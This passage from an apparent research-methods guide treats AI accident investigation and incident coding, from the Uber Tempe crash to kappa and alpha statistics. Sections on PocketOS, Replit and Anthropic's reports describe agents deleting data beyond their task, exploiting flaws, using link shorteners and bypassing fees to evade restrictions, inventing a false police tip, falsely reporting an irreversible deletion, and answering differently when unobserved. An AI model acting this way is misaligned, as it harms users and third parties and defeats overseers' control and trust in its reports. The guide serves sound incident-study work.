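With this record, the board could distinguish between rival explanations. The interior video showed the operator looking down toward the center console, where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. This counts against the explanation that she was watching the road and failed to see Herzberg in the dark. The timings also support but-for claims. At around 40 mph, a driver needs roughly three seconds' warning to react and stop, so an operator who noticed Herzberg half as early as the sensors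 did could probably have avoided hitting her. The Volvo's factory emergency braking might have softened the impact, but it was inactive while Uber's system was driving, according to METRO Magazine.

Published explanations of Herzberg's death varied. KQED blamed the disabled braking in 2018, and Fortune reported in November 2019 that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize jaywalkers. Later that month, the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), named the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. These explanations are compatible, since a change in any one of these factors might have saved Herzberg.

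The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is much less well documented. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described it on X on 25 April. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (roughly, "It's entirely this guy's fault"), reports that Crane blamed Cursor and the model, Claude Opus, while many readers blamed Crane.

Retellings add detail but perhaps little independent evidence. The OECD's machine-written summary mentions a 30-hour outage. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports an apology from the agent but wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. Baba Aissa writes that three months of customer data vanished, but *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026), which appears to describe the same event, calls the loss temporary. If all these accounts rely on Crane's post, their agreement on other points should count as evidence from a single source.

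Some causal claims are still well supported. The agent could not have erased both the database and its backups without access to both. A recent backup that the agent could not access would have saved most of the data, whatever led it to issue the command. Why it issued the command is much less certain. The agent may have misread a clear task, the task may have been ambiguous, or the agent may have mistaken the live database for a test copy. A researcher would need the full instructions, the commands and the reasoning trace from before the deletion to choose among these explanations. Without that evidence, the OECD's phrase "misinterpreting a routine task" is a hypothesis.

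### An agent's explanation is testimony

After an accident, users often ask the agent why it did what it did, and news stories repeat the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes one such answer in its headline: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

The model generates that sentence after the event, from whatever text is in its context, which may include an angry message from the user, so the sentence is not a log. The model will probably apologize whatever the cause was. If the researcher would expect an apology with probability 0.9 under every explanation, the likelihood ratio between any two explanations is 1, and the apology does not change their odds.

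The agent's answer can still supply leads, such as a folder or command that the researcher can look for in the logs. The Replit case shows why this check matters. The agent falsely claimed that nobody could reverse the deletion, and believing this delayed the recovery.

Reasoning traces are better evidence because the model produces them before the outcome, but they can mislead. In July 2026 Anthropic described its cybersecurity incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly called the real internet a simulation in its reasoning. In September the company withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

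By then Anthropic had also interrupted copies of the Mythos 5 transcript to question the model. The answers depended on the wording. The model normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but this rose to 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it took back the admission in 56% of cases. A researcher who asked only once could have reported either answer as the model's real view.

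### Hindsight and the search for a root cause

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had learned the outcome of an event judged that it had been more likely all along, and they were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them. Readers who blame Crane entirely for the PocketOS deletion may be making this mistake, since the agent's access might have looked ordinary to many of them a day earlier.

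One precaution is to write the timeline forward and note what each person could have known at each point. Another is to give a colleague the records of several sessions, each cut off at the same stage, and ask which one ended in a deletion. If the colleague can't tell, the warning signs were probably not obvious.

Examining clues one at a time can have a similar effect. Anthropic asked separate copies of Mythos 5 whether each output the model had received during the PyPI incident came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence after only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased, and the reruns support this. But the question may explain part of the gap, because it directed the copies' attention to something the original model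 had often not addressed.

The search for causes has no natural end. In Tempe, the operator was looking away from the road. An analyst can ask why Uber's procedures did not prevent this, then why regulators let Uber test cars with such procedures, and so on. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pointed out that analysts tend to stop when they reach a familiar kind of cause or one they know how to fix.

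How far back to trace an accident's causes depends on the purpose of the investigation. The NTSB issues recommendations to prevent future accidents, so it makes sense for the board to continue until it reaches organizations that can act on them. A prosecutor might stop at the operator. For PocketOS, a researcher could decide in advance to trace causes back to any decision that the company, Cursor or Anthropic could have made differently. Stating such a rule is better than calling the last cause found "the root cause". An investigation may also fail to identify a single root cause, as Anthropic's did when it examined its training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

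### When a company investigates itself

Companies have the best records of their own accidents, but they also have an interest in how those accidents are described. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) illustrates both. It covers four kinds of action: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on the agent's web tool.

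In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5was told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. It landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip. Anthropic could quote both the tip and the agent's instructions, which an outsider could not have done. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The tip mentioned someone "matching the description", but the page contained no description of the killer, so the model made this up.

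Outside evidence confirms part of the account. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, more than 11 weeks after the model sent it. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

Readers can't check most of the other cases in this way. Anthropic left out the organizations' names and gave less detail, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both reasons are sensible, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the real-world impact was "minimal".

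The company's explanation is also hard to test. Anthropic attributes most of the actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This fits an agent that evades a fee or a limit on its web tool. It fits the false tip less well, because no restriction seems to have blocked the task. A gap in the instructions explains how the tip was possible, but not why the model invented a witness. Anthropic could investigate this by rerunning the session, first with a rule against submitting forms and then with a rule against making false statements.

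A company also decides which records to search for incidents. Before its first report in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the explanation given at the time, that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic later discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Outsiders could not have run a search that large, nor could they have spotted the original omission.

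Anthropic's revised explanation attributed more of the fault to the models than its first one did. This makes it somewhat more credible, because a company that cared only about its image would have had little reason to publish a less flattering account. An independent investigation is a stronger check, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened and to employees who may share confidential information.

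In another case, an outside organization reported first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published an account of its own tests of Mythos 5 in August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. In 9 of the institute's 43 test runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Because the institute had run the tests and already published its findings, Anthropic could offer its own explanation of those nine runs, but readers could have noticed if it had omitted any.

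## Writing the codebook

Few accidents leave enough records for a full reconstruction, so researchers code the rest from less detailed accounts. The codebook defines the categories and the rules for applying them. Those rules can change a study's main finding even when nobody disputes the facts of any accident.

### Where the categories come from

Researchers can take categories from existing theory, draw them from the cases, or do both. Categories from theory make it easier to compare a study with earlier ones, but they can miss problems the theorists did not consider. Categories drawn from the cases fit those cases well but may not fit any others.

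In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. They started with an older taxonomy that covered only engineering failures, then added categories for use because in many incidents the problem lay in how people had used the system. One of the added categories, malicious use, became the largest in the study, with 198 incidents.

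In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children. They took broad categories of harm from general taxonomies, but found in a pilot that the narrower types, written with adults in mind, did not describe some cases well. They added new types, including sexualization, which became the most common harm to individual children, with 316 incidents.

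Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, developed the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy mainly from the cases, letting annotators create a new label whenever the existing ones did not fit. If a report lacks technical detail, annotators look up earlier incidents in which the system had the same goal, such as translation, and use those labels as a guide. This helps them label such reports, but it can also spread mistakes. Annotators who wrongly blamed biased data in the first few translation incidents would be more likely to blame it in the next one.

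Causes and harms need separate fields. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some taxonomies classify why an incident happened and others what harm it did. If coders in the hypothetical study had to pick one code from a list that included both "wrong folder" and "permanent data loss", many of the 30 deletions would fit both.

### From draft to final version

The researcher drafts the codebook, applies it to a few pilot cases and notes every case that was hard to place. A hard case usually means the codebook needs a clearer definition, a new category or a merger of two old ones. After each revision, the researcher recodes all the pilot cases, because a new rule can also affect cases that seemed easy. Once a round produces no further changes, the researcher fixes the codebook and codes the whole corpus. If a later case requires a change, the researcher has to recode everything.

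The two coders in the study by Li and colleagues trained on a random 10% of the incidents, then coded the rest separately. Ten percent of the hypothetical corpus would be three accidents, too few to reveal many problems, so practicing on deletions outside the corpus is better, as with the inclusion rules.

A good entry has a definition, a rule for including cases, a rule for excluding them, an example and a borderline example. An entry for the hypothetical study might look like this, with two real deletions as the examples:

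| Part | Entry for "wrong target" |
|---|---|
| Definition | The agent deleted data outside its task because it got a name, path or address wrong |
| Include if | The log or the command shows the agent's mistake |
| Exclude if | The agent correctly used a name or setting that was already wrong (code as "wrong configuration") |
| Example | Matt Shumer's files: the agent reportedly got a folder name wrong |
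| Borderline example | Bruno Lemos's database: the agent emptied the wrong table, but the project's settings pointed there (code as "wrong configuration") |

Borderline examples are especially useful because coders can agree on a definition and still apply it differently. Jiao and colleagues describe a case in which a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The harm could count as physical, but they coded it as a loss of freedom because the student had no bodily injury. Recording that reasoning helps other coders treat similar cases the same way.

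### One cause or several

Most accidents have several causes. A study that assigns one primary cause to each case gets shares that add up to 100%, but it needs a rule for choosing that cause.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) sorts 62 failures of AI agents into four layers: the individual agent, groups of interacting agents, human oversight, and operations such as monitoring and rollback. Each failure's primary layer is the earliest one that would have stopped the failure if that layer had worked correctly. Under this rule, the individual agent was the primary layer in 52 failures (84%) and human oversight in two (3%).

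The rule explains much of this result. The individual agent comes first in the order, and a well-designed agent could have avoided most of these failures, including many in which a human overseer also failed. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that the shares lean toward the first layer "by construction". They also recorded the other layers that contributed, and found that human oversight contributed to 69% of the failures and operations to 79%. If the rule had picked the last contributing layer, operations would have been primary in 49 of the 62 failures. The secondary codes also need caution, because two AI models that coded the same incidents produced lists of secondary layers that overlapped by only about 17% on average.

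Li and colleagues let coders record every failure that applied. When someone presented false information from an AI system in court, they coded both the system's false output and the user's failure to check it. Under a single-cause rule, they would have recorded only one of these failures.

Recording several causes per accident creates a different problem, because the number recorded depends on how closely the coders look. Li and colleagues' counts work out to about 1.1 failures per incident, while Pittaras and McGregor assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to their first 41 incidents. In a total of all labels, an accident with four labels counts four times as much as an accident with one. The share of accidents with each cause is therefore a better figure to report than the share of labels.

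### How far back to look

A codebook also has to specify whether coders record only the cause nearest to the harm or trace earlier causes as well. Jiao and colleagues counted only the nearest failure, which in the bag of chips case was the detector's mistake. They attribute the severity of the event to a procedure that did not require a person to confirm the alarm before armed police responded, but their totals do not include the missing check. Anyone who used the totals to judge the importance of human checks would miss this case.

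The researcher could code each hypothetical deletion in separate fields for the immediate cause, any safeguard that failed, and any earlier decision that made the deletion possible. This takes longer than picking one cause but is manageable with 30 cases.

The way a codebook groups its categories can matter as much as the categories themselves. Snap's chatbot My AI discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a violation of contextual norms, which they count as a failure of deployment. Li and colleagues have a category with almost the same name but define it differently, as systems failing to meet users' expectations, and count it as a failure of development and evaluation. The Snap case could reasonably be grouped under either deployment or development and evaluation, because the model produced the unsuitable replies and the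 company made it available to children.

Deployment is the largest group in the child study, with 779 incidents compared with 196 for model behavior. Violations of contextual norms make up 398 of the deployment incidents. If coders moved 292 of those 398 to model behavior, model behavior would become the largest group, which would weaken the conclusion that harm to children occurs mostly alongside failures outside the model.

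### When the report leaves something out

Reports often omit facts that a coder needs, so the codebook needs a rule for missing information. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page presents an early taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied to 100 incidents. Coders could answer "unclear" on whether harm occurred. They marked 44 incidents as unclear, 41 as harm and 15 as near misses. The share of incidents with recorded harm is therefore 41% if the unclear ones are included and 73% if they are excluded.

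The rule for coding deaths was to answer "false" if there was no evidence that anyone died. That gave 92 incidents without deaths and 8 with them. Treating missing information as "false" is fairly safe here, because a report would rarely leave out a death. It is much less safe for something like an approval setting, which a journalist may never have asked about.

Suppose that reports on the 30 hypothetical deletions confirm that 16 cases lacked an approval step and six had one, but don't mention the subject in the other eight. A coder who treats silence as "no approval step" gets the earlier figure of 24 of 30, or 80%. Leaving out the eight unknown cases gives 16 of 22, or 73%. The true share could be from 53% to 80%, and the study should report that range.

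The way a codebook treats missing information can also bias results toward what the researcher expects. In a separate part of their study, Telukunta and colleagues scored how well 35 organizations controlled their AI agents, and counted any control without public evidence as absent. All 35 fell in the lowest band. The researchers had predicted low scores, and this rule made them more likely. They call the scores lower bounds, but argue that the biggest gap, the lack of controls on groups of interacting agents, is probably real because none of the 22 tools they examined fully covered it. This argument has some force, but a company could have built its own controls without publishing them.

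Li and colleagues instead coded the worst-case scenario when a report did not establish whether harm had occurred. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. The report did not establish whether this was the right decision, so they coded the incident as if it had been wrong and the user had suffered significant harm. This rule keeps potentially serious events from being overlooked, but it mixes confirmed harms with assumed ones.

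Jiao and colleagues also considered the worst case, but recorded it as a separate flag so analysts can set those incidents aside. They left the field for harm to an individual empty in the 112 incidents (8.4%) whose reports did not support any category, but kept those incidents in the corpus for other counts.

### Marking what the coder inferred

Outsiders rarely know the technical cause of an accident, so coders often have to infer it. The GMF taxonomy has them label how certain each cause is. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a "known" cause almost certainly contributed to the failure and a "potential" cause probably did. Coders can also attach the passage that supports each label and a comment explaining their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of all labels were "potential".

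Separating known causes from potential ones affects which causes look important. Among known causes, distributional bias (roughly, a skew in the training data) ranks fourth with 39 incidents, behind unsafe exposure or access with 47 and lack of transparency with 42. Coders listed distributional bias as a potential cause in another 25 incidents, and adding these moves it to second place. A reader who saw only the combined totals would not know that the ranking depends on educated guesses.

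A coder would handle the same report very differently under the GMF labels, the worst-case rule and the CASE rule. Suppose a news story says that an agent ran a cleanup script that deleted a company's customer records, but doesn't mention backups or approval settings.

| Rule | Likely code for the deletion | What readers can't tell from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Known or potential (GMF) | "No approval step: potential", if the coder thinks this probable | How probable the coder thought it was |
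| Worst case (Li and colleagues) | Permanent loss of the records | Whether the company recovered the data |
| Would have prevented it (CASE) | Individual agent, because a well-designed agent would have checked the script | Whether approval or backups would also have prevented the loss |

A codebook can use all three rules together, since one is for marking certainty, another for rating the severity of the harm and the third for choosing a primary cause. Marking inferences takes little effort and is worth doing whichever rules the codebook uses.

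### The model behind the categories

Any list of causes depends on an accident model, meaning a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. An article from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns that people rarely recognize these models explicitly. Three methods with different models are common in safety research:

| Method | How it explains an accident | What the analyst produces | Weakness |
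|---|---|---|---|
| HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification System) | Failures line up at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and the organization | Codes from a fixed list | The original version has no level for regulators or government |
| AcciMap | Decisions and events interact at every level, from equipment up to government | A diagram that links them | It has no fixed categories, so results depend more on the analyst and are harder to combine |
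| STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) | The controls that should have kept the system safe were missing or inadequate, or lacked good feedback | A diagram of who controls what, with the flaws in each control | It takes time and expertise, and complex human factors are hard to place |

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied these and five other methods to the Uber crash in Tempe. Their AcciMap contains 39 decisions, actions and events, including the lack of national and international standards for testing automated cars. The original HFACS has no category for missing standards. Stanton and colleagues recommend AcciMap, but they concede that its good score on some of their criteria is unsurprising because those criteria come from the work of Jens Rasmussen, who created the method.

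Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight manuals for accident investigators and concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its accident model. They add that organizations typically then fix the specific problems investigators found. Any kind of cause the model leaves out is therefore likely to go uncorrected.

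Comparing several analyses of the same accident gives more direct evidence. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared four analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. The causes overlapped by 65% between the two analyses that used STAMP and by 38% between the two that used AcciMap. Between analyses that used different methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. The drop suggests that the choice of method mattered a great deal, although there were only four studies and different people carried them out. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, also found significant differences when separate analysts applied HFACS, AcciMap and STAMP to a gorge accident that killed six students and their teacher.

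The same thing can happen with the hypothetical case in which an agent deleted customer records after a user approved it. Suppose the prompt showed only the name of the agent's faulty cleanup script, and the user, who had already approved 60 other requests that afternoon, clicked "approve" without opening the script.

- Under HFACS, the click is an unsafe act, and fatigue is one of the conditions behind it. If the codebook makes the failure nearest to the harm the primary cause, the coder records "user error".
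- Under STAMP, the user is supposed to control the agent and needs accurate feedback to do so. The prompt did not show the deletion, so the coder records "inadequate feedback".

Both codes fit the facts, but the HFACS code suggests training users and the STAMP code suggests changing the prompt. HFACS comes from aviation, where people commit the unsafe acts. A coder who treated the agent as an operator would probably choose the faulty script as the unsafe act instead. A codebook for AI accidents should therefore state which model it uses and whether an agent can commit an unsafe act. The researcher can also code the corpus under a second model and check whether the main finding changes.

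### Signs that a codebook is failing

A large "other" category means that the codebook doesn't describe the accidents well. This can happen to a codebook that once worked if the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". If nine of the 30 hypothetical deletions ended up there, the researcher should read the nine together and look for a shared cause. Adding categories makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones, so it helps to keep the old codes alongside the new.

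Unused categories are also worth reviewing. Jiao and colleagues list 38 types of harm that they never assigned. Some, such as noise pollution, probably don't come up in reports about children. But "anxiety / distress" also went unused, while coders did use "emotional distress". The two labels probably overlap, and the codebook needs only one.

Categories that almost always occur together may also overlap. In the CASE study, 43 of the 52 failures with the individual agent as the primary layer also involved the operations layer. Telukunta and colleagues interpret this as evidence that failures spread across layers. However, their operations layer includes a lack of monitoring, and a coder can find some monitoring that would have helped in almost any accident. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher can try to describe a realistic accident that involves no operations failure. If there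 is none, the category is too broad.

It is harder for outsiders to detect a rule that changed after the researcher saw the results. Suppose the researcher in the hypothetical study first codes 12 cases as "user error" and 8 as "unclear prompt", then decides that any prompt that doesn't mention deletion is unclear. Three cases move, and unclear prompts now outnumber user errors 11 to 9. The new rule may well be better, but the researcher should log the change, as with the inclusion rules, and publish both counts.

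## Measuring agreement between coders

Two people can apply the same codebook to the same 30 accidents and get different counts. A reader then can't tell how much of a finding comes from the accidents and how much from the person who coded them. Researchers check for this by having a second person code the cases and measuring how often the two agree.

### Coding the cases twice

Both coders get the codebook and the same documents. They work separately and don't discuss any case until both have finished. Taking the cases in different orders helps, because people's standards tend to shift as they go along, and coders who follow the same order may shift together. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of hidden failures in AI agents, describes another precaution against this drift, which is to compare each new case with earlier ones in the same category.

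The researcher then locks both sets of codes and calculates the agreement before the coders discuss their disagreements and settle on a final code for each case. The study's counts use these consensus codes, but the agreement figure must use the original ones, since agreement after consensus is always 100%. In their study of incidents involving children, Jiao and colleagues drew 150 of the 1,331 incidents at random and calculated agreement from the codes two coders had recorded before discussing them. The hypothetical corpus has only 30 accidents, so the second coder can code all of them.

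Measuring agreement requires a second coder who cannot see the first coder's answers. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check all 487 records in their Agent Incident Registry, but that reviewer could see the existing labels. A reviewer can easily accept an existing label, especially if two codes are defensible, so high agreement might have meant only that the reviewer seldom objected. They therefore report no agreement figure.

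Instead, they tested how much the doubtful labels could change the result. They had marked the agent's role as debatable in 113 records. Real harm occurred in 33% of the records in which the agent acted, or 32% if the debatable records are excluded. Recoding the debatable records to make this share as low or as high as possible gives a range of 27% to 42%. The range is useful, but it covers only the labels that somebody had already doubted.

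The choice of second coder also matters, because someone who helped write the codebook will know things it leaves out. Halpin, in *Inter coder agreement in qualitative coding* (2024), calls agreement within such a team internal reliability, and argues that measuring it with a statistic risks an "illusion of rigor" if the researcher has no interest in whether outsiders could get the same results. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of failures in how AI systems are measured, used a harder test. An engineer from outside the project classified 20 incidents using only the definitions of six classes and a description of each incident. For the hypothetical study, a good second coder would be someone who took no part in discussions of the codebook.

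### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose the two coders have to decide whether, in each of the 30 hypothetical accidents, the agent had more access than the task needed.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| First coder: no | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 30 |

They agree in 24 cases, so percent agreement is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80. This sounds good, but two people who both answer "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for that:

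kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each kept the same share of "yes" answers but assigned them to cases at random. Both would then say "yes" in 22/30 × 20/30 = 0.489 of cases and "no" in 8/30 × 10/30 = 0.089, for a total of 0.578. Kappa is therefore 0.222 ÷ 0.422 = 0.53, which means the coders' agreement was a little more than halfway from chance to perfect.

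With only 30 cases, this figure is very uncertain. An approximate standard error is

√(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ number of cases) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

which comes to 0.173. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.87. The formula treats chance agreement as if it were known exactly, but a fuller version gives nearly the same interval, 0.20 to 0.85. If the same coders went on to code many more accidents of this kind, their kappa could plausibly turn out poor or excellent. Narrowing the interval to 0.10 on either side would take roughly 345 accidents.

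Studies with more than two coders often use an extension called Fleiss' kappa. The statistician Kilem Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that a widely used formula for kappa's variance, which software packages such as SPSS have included, is not valid for confidence intervals.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

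The coders disagree in 6 of 30 cases, so the observed disagreement is 0.20. The expected disagreement for alpha comes from pooling all 60 codes, 42 "yes" and 18 "no". Two codes drawn at random from this pool differ with probability 2 × 42 × 18 ÷ (60 × 59) = 0.427, so alpha is 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.427 = 0.53.

Alpha and kappa give the same value here, but alpha can also handle missing codes, any number of coders and ordered categories. If coders rate the severity of each data loss, alpha can treat "minor" versus "severe" as a bigger disagreement than "minor" versus "moderate". *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) needed all this flexibility because 16 volunteers scored reports about AI models on an ordered scale, and the pairs of volunteers changed from item to item. Their scores matched exactly in 85% of 390 comparisons and were within one point in 96%. Alpha was 0.75 for reports published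 with a model's release and 0.83 for reports published later.

Neither statistic determines how to code the six disputed accidents in the hypothetical study. If the coders discuss them and decide that the agent had too much access in three, the consensus count is 21 of 30, or 70%. If they had decided all six the same way, the count would have been 18 or 24, so the study can report 70% with a range of 60% to 80%. Readers will probably find that range more useful than kappa, because it is in the same units as the finding. Bouke did something similar with an audit of 102 safety evaluations of AI agents. The audit found that 26 evaluations treated safe stopping as an outcome in its own right. Reading every ambiguous answer favorably raised that number to 38, which is still fewer than half.

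Settling disputes involves judgment too. A first and a second coder worked on the evaluations. Bouke then tightened the codebook, and a third pass reviewed 550 decisions from 50 evaluations. The final answer matched only the first coder in 211 decisions and only the second coder in 51. The first coder may have been more careful, but a consensus can also lean toward whoever is more senior or wrote the codebook. Briefly recording the reason for each decision lets readers judge which explanation fits.

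### When a category is rare

High agreement and a very low kappa can come from the same data. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents. Two annotators separately labeled each of 300 records with up to five of 32 response types. Both used "conflict of interest protections" for 1 record, only the first used it for 2, only the second for 7, and neither for the other 290. For this type, their agreement was 0.97 and their kappa was 0.17.

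Kappa is low despite agreement of 0.97 because both annotators almost never used the label. Two people who each apply a label at random to 1% to 3% of records will agree on about 96% of all records. That leaves only 4 percentage points for improving on chance, and the nine disagreements take up most of them. Kappa gives the fairer impression in this case, since the high agreement comes almost entirely from records that neither annotator labelled. Of the 10 records to which at least one annotator gave the label, they agreed on one.

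A rare category can still have a high kappa. Both annotators applied "environmental impact management" to the same 10 records and to no others, which gives a kappa of 1.00. But in a small corpus, kappa for a rare category can depend on a single case. Suppose the coders of the 30 hypothetical accidents record whether anyone was physically hurt. If both find the same single case, kappa is 1. If only one coder finds it, kappa is 0, even though they still agree on 29 of 30 cases. The researcher can conclude only that 30 accidents are too few to test a category that comes up once.

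Gwet devised a statistic called AC1 to avoid these swings, and his handbook chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* presents it as a "paradox-resistant" alternative to kappa. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For a yes-or-no question, that estimate is

2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the average share of "yes" answers. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, this can never exceed 0.5. It also shrinks as one answer becomes more common, whereas kappa's estimate grows. The table shows what this does to four sets of codes.

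| Codes | Both yes / only first / only second / both no | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much access (hypothetical) | 18 / 4 / 2 / 6 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| The same number of disputes, but "yes" is more common (hypothetical) | 23 / 4 / 2 / 1 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Conflict of interest protections | 1 / 2 / 7 / 290 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Both coders say "yes" to a random 90% of cases (hypothetical) | 81% / 9% / 9% / 1% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.78 |

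The coders disagree equally often in the first two rows, yet kappa drops from 0.53 to 0.14. Some statisticians recommend AC1 as a first choice for this reason.

AC1 can be high even when the coding is poor, as the last two rows show. Coders who never opened the files would get an AC1 of 0.78, and the annotators who agreed on one record in 10 get 0.97. AC1 also isn't on the same scale as kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial", don't apply to AC1. Researchers who switch to AC1 after getting a disappointing kappa will nearly always report a higher number without having improved their codes. Printing the four counts avoids the problem, since anyone can calculate either statistic from them.

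The choice of summary matters even more for a whole study. The two annotators in the study by Popchanovska and colleagues made the same yes-or-no decision about 95% of the time across all 32 types of response, with a pooled kappa of 0.76. They shared 66% of all the labels that either of them applied, and they gave exactly the same set of labels to 27% of the records. All four figures are correct, but the 27% would matter to someone looking up a single incident, while someone comparing the totals for different responses would care more about agreement on each type.

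### What coders disagree about

Three studies of AI incidents give a sense of how well coders agree in practice. One is by Bouke and another by Jiao and colleagues. The third, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), analyzed 156 serious failures in a Microsoft system that runs AI models for customers.

| Study | What the coders had to decide | Incidents coded twice | Result |
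|---|---|---|---|
| Bouke | Whether several agents coordinated | 22 | kappa 0.74 (86% agreement) |
| Bouke | Whether the agent stopped safely | 22 | kappa 0.62 (77%) |
| Bouke | Whether the agent could have completed the task within its limits | 22 | kappa 0.33 (55%) |
| Jiao and colleagues | The kind of harm | 150 | alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | The failure nearest to the harm | 150 | alpha 0.67 |
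| Jiao and colleagues | Whether to flag a plausible worst case because harm was unconfirmed | 150 | kappa 0.58 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | The root cause, from four categories | 31 | kappa 0.89 |

The studies were designed differently, so their agreement figures can't be used to rank the teams. Bouke's second coder worked blind from the same primary sources and covered every incident. But there were only 22 incidents, so the interval around the kappa of 0.33 is wide, from about 0.02 to 0.64 by the approximate formula. Ranganathan and colleagues first had two people label about a fifth of the incidents and used the disagreements to improve the rules. Five engineers then labeled about 31 incidents each, and the team relabeled a random 31, about six from each engineer.

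Ranganathan and colleagues report an interval of 0.75 to 1.00 for their kappa. They put the raw agreement at about 90%, which looks slightly too low. About 60% of all incidents fell into one category and 20% into another, so chance agreement should be around 0.42. Agreement on 28 of the 31 would give a kappa of 0.83, and agreement on 29 would give 0.89, so the true figure was probably 29, or 94%.

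Causes are often harder to code than harms. Jiao and colleagues found somewhat lower agreement on failures than on harms, although a gap of 0.06 could easily be due to chance in a sample of 150. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) also found lower agreement on causes. Its coders read 65 articles and reached a kappa of 0.84 on the consequences of unfair software and 0.73 on the root causes.

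Coders are likely to agree less often about causes than about harms. A news story nearly always describes the harm, because the harm is why someone wrote it, but the reporter may not know the cause. If the codebook allows only one cause, coders also have to choose among several real ones. Some causes differ only in what the user intended, and a report may contain little evidence of that. Coders in the child study had particular trouble telling improper use from malicious use.

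Agreement seems to depend mainly on how much the coders have to infer. The distinction between causes and harms explains only part of the table, since the worst-case flags concern harm and had the lowest agreement in the child study. Bouke's lowest figure was for a question about the task, and almost all the disagreements on it were between a definite answer and "unknown", because one coder read a judgment into the report and the other declined to. The amount of inference would also explain the high agreement on causes in Ranganathan and colleagues' study, where the coders were engineers with access to internal reports on each failure and had only four broad categories to choose from.

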